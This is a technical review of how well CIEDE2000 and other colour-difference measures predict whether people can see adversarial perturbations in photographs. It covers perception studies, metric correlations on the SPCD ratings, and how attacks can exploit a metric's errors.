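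In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used noise to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Observers judged 30 pairs of images at each noise limit. They were wrong 11.7% of the time at 16 levels and apparently about 39% at 8, and did no better than chance at 4. Xu and colleagues took this last result to mean that the images were indistinguishable, but they did not run an equivalence test.

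*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that developed PerC-AL, describes attacks on models that take both images and text. People flagged 42% of the altered images at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because someone who sees nothing is still right half the time when choosing between two images. If we correct for guessing, an error rate of 11.7% means people saw the change in about 77% of pairs, and an error rate of 39% means about 22%. The two studies therefore roughly agree at 8 levels, where people noticed the noise about a quarter of the time, but they disagree at 16 levels. The 42% and 27.4% may also include false alarms.

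Attack papers often limit perturbations to 8 levels, but these results suggest that noise within that limit can still be visible. *RAID* (2025), which introduces a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 and LPIPS of 0.09 for its images at 8 levels. It presents these scores as evidence of low distortion but does not call the perturbations imperceptible.

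The results do not apply directly to colour attacks. PerC-AL makes a few large changes, while attacks with an RGB limit often change most values by close to the limit. We can therefore infer little from data on 16-level noise across a whole photograph about whether people would see a few changes of that size in vivid colours.

*Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (Quan, 2020) provides some evidence that colour matters as well as the size of the change. 165 online workers looked at single images and said whether someone had altered each one to fool an AI system. Quan made the images from 20 photographs, using GenAttack with three norms and Boundary Attack with L2, and saved them at different stages of each attack. GenAttack with L2 produced much smaller L2 changes than Boundary Attack, but its images did not look better to the workers.

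In one photograph of a squirrel, the GenAttack version had a visible colour cast on the neck with a root-mean-square change of only about 4 levels, while the Boundary Attack version had no such cast at about 7. Each percentage in the study rests on only 100 judgments, so small differences between attacks mean little. The result supports the premise behind colour distance, that the size of an RGB change is an unreliable guide to its visibility, but it doesn't show that CIEDE2000 is a better guide. Quan's own solution was a measure based on edges and texture.

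### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies separates the effect of CIEDE2000 from that of an RGB norm at equal attack strength. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Choose photographs with a range of colours and textures, including smooth vivid areas, where CIEDE2000 should help, and smooth grey ones, where it should not.
2. Attack every photograph with the same optimiser and change only the distance it minimises: L2, the 1976 CIELAB difference or a correct version of CIEDE2000.
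3. Raise each attack's confidence margin until its images fool a second classifier equally often, and repeat this at several levels of success. With tiny perturbations, people might see nothing under any of the distances.
4. Show each observer two pairs on a calibrated screen. One pair contains the original twice, and the other contains the original and the altered image. The observer picks the pair that contains a difference.
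5. Show every observer images from all three attacks, but each photograph only once.

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes a study with part of this design. It used 80 photographs and 35 participants, and attacked each photograph once in the ordinary way and once with a variant meant to be less visible. Including the 1976 colour difference would show whether the later corrections in CIEDE2000 help an attacker.

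If people were right 65% of the time for L2 images and 60% for CIEDE2000 images, the experiment would need about 1,500 judgments per attack for an 80% chance of a significant result. That is 30 people each judging 50 images from each attack. To show that the CIEDE2000 perturbations are practically invisible, the experiment would have to show that accuracy was below 53%. If the true accuracy were 50%, this would take about 1,700 judgments for the same 80% chance. A real study would need more in both cases, because judgments from the same person tend to be similar.

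An easier first step would need no new observers. Fazlija and colleagues have published their images and ratings, so anyone could compute the CIEDE2000 difference between each altered image and its original and compare it with the ratings. Because the images differ in size, this calculation should use the root-mean-square difference per pixel instead of C2. The results could then be compared with those for the 15 metrics in their study. But most of the alterations are large and easy to see, so a poor result would not show that the formula fails for faint noise.

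## Where the formula fails as a stand-in for human judgment

CIEDE2000 estimates how different two plain colour samples look to an average observer under fixed conditions. A photograph on a screen departs from nearly all of these conditions. Some departures make adversarial noise less visible than its score suggests, and others make it more visible. The latter matter more, because an attack that minimises the score will tend to exploit them.

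### The conditions in the standard

ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2022), the second edition of the CIEDE2000 standard, lists the formula's reference conditions. The right-hand column below describes an adversarial photograph seen from 60 cm on a monitor with 100 pixels per inch.

| | Reference condition | Adversarial photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simulated daylight (D65) at 1,000 lux | Whatever the room and screen provide |
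| Background | Uniform mid-grey, L* of 50 | The surrounding pixels |
| Size | The pair spans more than 4° of the visual field | One pixel spans about 0.02° |
| Separation | The samples touch | The original is beside the image, or absent |
| Difference | 0 to 5 CIELAB units | Mostly well below 1 |
| Texture | No visible pattern | Usually some |
| Observer | Normal colour vision | Anyone |

At this distance, 4° covers about 165 pixels, more than half the width of a 299-pixel photograph. The standard also refers users to a 2019 CIE report on the formula's limitations for differences below 2 CIELAB units. Most of PerC-AL's changes are in that range.

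Users can adjust the factors k<sub>L</sub>, k<sub>C</sub> and k<sub>H</sub> when conditions differ. Doubling k<sub>C</sub> and k<sub>H</sub> would halve the 0.48 score for the blue step on vivid green. But the factors apply to a whole comparison, so they would have the same effect in a smooth sky as in a hedge.

The distance between two samples has a modest effect on how different they look. *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and colleagues, 2026) summarises twelve earlier experiments on this effect. In one, by Guan and Luo, samples with only a hairline between them looked 8% more different than samples three inches apart. In another, a gap made lightness differences harder to see but chromatic differences easier to see. CIEDE2000 therefore slightly overstates how visible a change is when someone looks back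 and forth between two photographs. This may help an attack that changes lightness more than it helps one that changes chroma.

A viewer can also notice noise without seeing the original image, by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. If an attack raises blue by 5 levels in one pixel and lowers it by 5 in the next, the gap between them can grow by 10 levels, although each has changed by only 5. CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with its original value, so it does not measure this contrast.

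### Fine noise

The eye blurs fine detail, and it blurs differences in colour more than differences in brightness. A mid-grey area, (128, 128, 128), can be turned into a chequerboard by raising blue by 15 levels in every other pixel and lowering it by 15 in the rest. The raised pixels score about 7.7 and the lowered ones about 7.6. By those scores, the pattern should be obvious. But if the eye blends the squares completely, it receives their average light, which scores only about 0.7 against the original grey. That difference exists only because the sRGB curve makes 15 levels up add slightly more light than 15 levels down remove.

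S-CIELAB, which Zhang and Wandell introduced in 1997, accounts for this blending. It separates an image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, blurs each roughly as the eye would, and then computes colour differences. The amount of blur depends on how many pixels fit into a degree of the visual field, so the user has to know the viewing distance.

*Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest test of this correction. It uses 375 images from TID2013, a collection of damaged photographs that people had rated for quality. The images come from 25 photographs, with three kinds of distortion at five strengths each. The distortions are noise from rounding colour values, dithering (which imitates missing colours with fine dots) and coloured fringes. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.703 for CIEDE2000,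 0.714 for the 1976 distance and 0.764 for S-CIELAB.

Blurring helped somewhat, but the five corrections that CIEDE2000 adds to the 1976 distance did not. A gap of 0.011 on 375 images is too small to show that the older formula is better, but it does not support the idea that an attack needs CIEDE2000 to hide noise. The test is indirect, because people rated quality and none of the distortions was adversarial.

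### Texture and large areas

The same noise is usually easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. The CIEDE2000 standard assumes samples without a pattern, so the formula overstates the visibility of noise in busy areas. SSIM allows for this visual masking, at least roughly. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels falls on an area whose own standard deviation is *s*. If the noise is unrelated to the texture, the part of SSIM that compares contrast and structure is

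$$\frac{2s^2 + 58.5}{2s^2 + 25 + 58.5},$$

where 25 is the variance of the noise and 58.5 is a constant that SSIM normally uses on the 0-to-255 scale. In a flat area, with *s* at 0, the result is 0.70. In a busy area, with *s* at 40, it is 0.99. The noise costs about 40 times as much in the flat area, whereas CIEDE2000 would give it much the same score in both if their average colours matched.

In the test on damaged photographs, SSIM had a correlation of 0.776, higher than CIEDE2000's, even though the version Wang and colleagues used ignores colour. This fits the view that surroundings matter more than colour accuracy when people judge noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because SSIM also differs from CIEDE2000 in other ways.

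The formula may make the opposite error in smooth areas. In a pale sky with an L* of 85, the lightness weight S<sub>L</sub> divides lightness differences by about 1.5. If, as Luo suggested, this weight reflects the crispening effect, it applies to pale samples on a mid-grey background. In a photograph, a sky pixel is surrounded by more sky, so the differences should look larger, and the formula would understate them by about a third. Nobody seems to have tested this with adversarial noise, but Bassett and Graves saw flaws in the sky of their submarine photograph.

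The accumulated difference C2 also understates how visible a coherent change is relative to fine noise. If an attacker raises blue by 15 levels across a whole block of grey pixels, each pixel scores 7.7, almost the same as in the chequerboard, so C2 is nearly equal for the two. Blurring, however, removes most of the chequerboard and leaves the middle of the block unchanged.

The right weight for area is less clear. Hong and Luo's measure gives more weight to large uniform regions and to large differences. On the edited photographs described below, its correlation with human ratings was 0.810, slightly lower than CIEDE2000's 0.821. But the edits mostly altered whole photographs, so they were a poor test of whether people notice a tinted patch. A tint over a whole photograph has no edge inside the picture and can be hard to detect without the original.

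### Screens, distance and dark colours

The conversion from RGB to CIELAB assumes a particular kind of screen. Wang and colleagues note that an sRGB photograph can look too vivid on a monitor with a wider range of colours if the software does not correct for the difference. The perturbation then becomes more vivid too, so the formula understates the colour difference a viewer sees.

CIEDE2000 can match human judgment much less closely on ordinary screens than in the laboratory. *Helmlab* (2026), which introduces a family of colour spaces for interface design, measures the mismatch with STRESS, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100. CIEDE2000 had a STRESS of 29.2 on laboratory samples, but 62.5 on 3,552 judgments that at least 71 people made on their own monitors.

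The new metric had a STRESS of 23.3 on these judgments, but its developers collected them while building it, and they caution that the data cannot replace a controlled experiment. CIEDE2000's poor result may have causes other than the screens, such as pairs of colours more than 5 units apart. The result shows that the scores become less reliable, but not whether CIEDE2000 overestimates or underestimates the differences people see.

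Viewing distance may matter less for overall colour than for noise. *Multiscale Sliced Wasserstein Distances as Perceptual Color Difference Measures* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports informal tests in which people's perception of colour in photographs stayed fairly stable as resolution and distance changed. But moving from 60 cm to 30 cm doubles the visual angle of every pixel, so fine noise that the eye blends at 60 cm can become visible at 30 cm. Enlarging a photograph on a phone can also make noise visible.

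Even on a good screen, CIEDE2000 is unreliable for colours with a luminance below 1 candela per square metre. Nobody has verified it above 100. On a screen whose white is 100, like the one Wang and colleagues used, greys darker than about level 25 fall below 1.

Room light makes differences between dark colours harder to see. The formula gives a difference of about 0.9 when a pixel rises from (10, 10, 10) to (15, 15, 15). On the same screen, this raises the luminance from 0.30 to 0.48 candelas per square metre, an increase of 57%. If the room adds 1 candela per square metre of reflected light, the increase is only 13%. The formula therefore probably overstates how visible noise in shadows is in a lit room. In a dark room, it could err in either direction, because the lightness weight near black is disputed.

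### Differences between observers

CIEDE2000 describes the average judgment of people with normal colour vision, but individuals differ, especially over the small colour differences typical of adversarial perturbations. In an experiment by Xu and Yaguchi that Kadyrgali and colleagues summarise, disagreement between observers was about 40% higher for small colour differences than for larger ones. A limit set at the average observer's threshold will therefore allow some changes that more sensitive viewers can see.

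About one man in twelve of northern European descent has some form of red-green colour-vision deficiency, and far fewer women do. For these viewers the formula overstates many differences between reds and greens. It probably does not overstate blue-yellow differences, which are the changes colour attacks tend to make in vivid greens. No one has tested this with adversarial images. The photographic studies do not help, since Wang and colleagues admitted only people who passed a colour-vision test. Age also matters, because the lens of the eye yellows and lets less blue light through.

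### Ratings of photographs

Wang and colleagues also built SPCD, a collection of 30,000 pairs of photographs with human ratings of the colour difference. Twenty people rated every pair over four months. They sat in a dark room, one metre from a calibrated monitor, and compared each pair with five pairs of greys that ranged from identical to about 13 CIELAB units apart.

In 19,995 pairs, the two images were the same photograph, usually altered by Photoshop edits, by an iPhone filter or by being displayed with the wrong colour profile. The other 10,005 pairs showed the same scene photographed with different smartphones, so the images did not line up exactly. A pair's score under a formula such as CIEDE2000 is the average colour difference over all pixels. The table shows rank correlations between these scores and the human ratings.

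| Measure | Same photograph, edited | Different phones | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 difference | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.666 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.821 | 0.563 | 0.686 |
| S-CIELAB | 0.819 | 0.522 | 0.657 |
| SSIM | 0.549 | 0.044 | 0.324 |
| LPIPS | 0.683 | 0.239 | 0.439 |
| CD-Net | 0.870 | 0.776 | 0.842 |

CD-Net is a small neural network that Wang and colleagues trained on the ratings. It represents each pixel and its surroundings with 12 numbers, instead of CIELAB's three coordinates, and measures colour difference as distance in that 12-dimensional space. CD-Net agrees with people nearly as well as two small panels of people agree with each other. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the 20 observers into two groups of ten, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.864.

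The figure for all pairs understates how well CIEDE2000 works for adversarial images. Most of these images line up exactly with their originals, so the results for edited photographs are the relevant ones. On those photographs, none of the 33 existing measures in the comparison did better than CIEDE2000, and CD-Net beat it by 0.049.

Part of CD-Net's advantage comes from fitting a better colour transformation to photographs rather than from using surrounding pixels. A version limited to single pixels had a correlation of 0.769 on all pairs, about halfway between CIEDE2000 and the full network. A version limited to 11-by-11 windows reached 0.838.

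Later metrics raised the scores further. *Learning a Deep Color Difference Metric for Photographic Images* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CD-Flow, a trained network that analyses an image at six scales. It reached 0.904 on edited photographs and 0.865 on all pairs. The measure from He and colleagues needs no training and compares the sets of small patches in two images instead of matching pixels by position. It reached 0.772 on all pairs and did well when the images did not line up, but it scored 0.755 on edited photographs, lower than CIEDE2000.

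The highest correlation reported so far for all pairs seems to be 0.902, from *Attention-Based Color Difference Perception for Photographic Images* (2025), which combines a convolutional network with a vision transformer. The paper describes only a random split of the image pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues kept all the pairs from each scene together, so that no scene appeared in both the training and test data. If the random split put pairs from one scene in both sets, the network could have benefited from having seen that scene, and the gain over CD-Flow would be partly an artefact. The two 2026 studies of colour difference, by Kadyrgali and colleagues and in *Helmlab*, use plain colours, so they do not update the photographic results.

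None of these correlations measures how well CIEDE2000 ranks adversarial noise, and a measure can rank large edits correctly but faint noise badly. The typical difference in SPCD is about 3.5 CIELAB units and comes from an edit that people would recognise as a change of style. PerC-AL's perturbations average less than half a unit of CIEDE2000 per pixel, even at a confidence margin of 40.

### Optimising against a measure

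Even a high correlation with human judgment on adversarial noise would not make CIEDE2000 a safe limit. Researchers measure the correlation on images chosen without regard to the formula's mistakes, but an attack searches for images with low scores, which can include those whose visible difference the formula underestimates.

Suppose the formula's score for any change is typically about 30% too high or too low, at random, and an attacker has 100 possible changes that fool the classifier equally well and look equally strong to people. On average, the lowest of the 100 scores will be slightly under half its correct value. If the limit is a score of 1, the attacker can enlarge the change with that score until it looks like a difference of about 2. With ten candidates, the lowest score would still be about 37% too low. A real attack has far more choices, across 89,401 pixels and three channels,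 but they are not independent chances because the errors for similar colours are related.

Wang and colleagues started with random noise, or with a recoloured copy of a photograph, and adjusted the pixels until a colour-difference measure rated the result as almost identical to the original photograph. They did this with CD-Net and with four larger networks that they had trained on the same ratings. The final scores were far below the just-noticeable difference for all five. The procedure recovered the original when it used CD-Net, but with the other four networks it produced images that looked completely different from the original, with obvious distortions.

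One of those four networks, a ResNet-18, correlated better with human ratings of ordinary photographs than CD-Net did, at 0.889 against 0.842 on all pairs. But it gave some of its lowest scores to images that no person would confuse with the original. He and colleagues had a similar result with their own measure. When it used too few scales, the optimised image scored near zero despite broken objects and missing detail. Five scales were enough to fix this for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

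CIEDE2000 cannot fail as badly as these networks. A correct implementation gives zero only when two pixels have the same colour, and for ordinary RGB colours its weights shrink a CIELAB difference by a factor of roughly ten at most. An attack therefore cannot reach a score near zero with a completely different image, but it can accumulate many moderate underestimates.

The formula is most likely to depart from human judgment on vivid colours. The green patch that Zhao and colleagues used has a chroma of 113, which is probably more vivid than most of the painted and dyed samples used to develop the formula. The chroma weight keeps rising linearly beyond those samples, so its value of 6 at that patch may not be supported by judgments of any real sample. Television engineers have also found that CIEDE2000 underestimates errors near the pure blue of ordinary screens. An attack that moves its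 changes into vivid colours, and often into the blue channel, therefore relies on the formula where the evidence for it is weakest.

### Replies and replacements

CIEDE2000 can be inexact and still improve on the RGB norms used in most attack papers, which an attacker can exploit in the same way. A 15-level change in the blue channel has the same L2 size on vivid green as on mid-grey, but its CIEDE2000 scores on the two colours differ by a factor of 16.

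The limited direct evidence supports this reply. Kadyrgali and colleagues cite a study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which CIEDE2000 outperformed root-mean-square error, a rescaled L2 norm, at judging image quality. In Kadyrgali and colleagues' own experiment, seven people rated the similarity of each of 2,000 pairs of plain colours. A linear model of the differences in red, green and blue explained only 48% of the variation in the ratings, even with weights fitted to the data. Adding other colour descriptions and using a more flexible model raised this to 70%. Wang and colleagues did not include a plain RGB distance among their 33 measures, so their results do not show whether CIEDE2000 outperforms it on photographs.

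An attacker could compensate for the formula's errors by tightening the limit. If CIEDE2000 understated visibility by at most a factor of two, halving the permitted difference would keep perturbations no more visible than intended. But this requires knowing the largest error, which nobody has measured for noise in photographs. A tighter limit would also rule out some of the larger RGB changes that colour difference is used to allow.

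Adding a spatial model, such as the blurring in S-CIELAB, corrects the formula's treatment of fine noise, but an attack that minimised S-CIELAB would push its changes into the finest patterns, where the blur removes them from the score. In the chequerboard example, changes of 15 levels on grey could get a tenth of their former score. They would be invisible at the assumed viewing distance but could appear when someone leaned closer or zoomed in. Resizing the image would also tend to average them away, which would weaken the attack.

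LPIPS compares the activations of a neural network, which respond to patterns as well as colours. On the three noise-like distortions its correlation was 0.842, compared with 0.703 for CIEDE2000. FLIP, which combines blurring in a colour space with a check for changed edges, reached 0.882. Wang and colleagues suggest that the developers of LPIPS and FLIP may have used similar images in training, which would inflate both scores.

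LPIPS does badly on the uniform patches used to fit CIEDE2000, where CIEDE2000 is strongest. Its STRESS there was 81.9, against 29.0 for CIEDE2000. It also ranked differences between edited photographs less well than CIEDE2000 did. Its results also vary more between papers. Three papers using SPCD report correlations of 0.439, 0.490 and 0.396 for LPIPS on all pairs, but 0.685 or 0.686 for CIEDE2000. An attack limited by LPIPS alone might therefore hide its noise well but noticeably shift the colour of a smooth area.

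Like NIMA, LPIPS is a neural network, so adversarial noise could distort its score. An attacker can follow its gradient, as ALMA does, to look for such noise. Wang and colleagues did not include LPIPS in their recovery experiment, but four other deep networks failed there, so LPIPS may fail too.

CD-Net is the most promising replacement among the measures with published tests. It beat CIEDE2000 on edited photographs and on noise-like distortions, where its correlation was 0.813, but did worse on uniform patches, with a STRESS of 38.9. PerC-AL and ALMA could minimise it without major changes. Optimising it recovered the original image in a test by Wang and colleagues, but that test was easy because the only aim was to lower the score. In an attack, the classifier's gradient also pulls the image away from the original, which can push the optimiser towards CD-Net's remaining errors.
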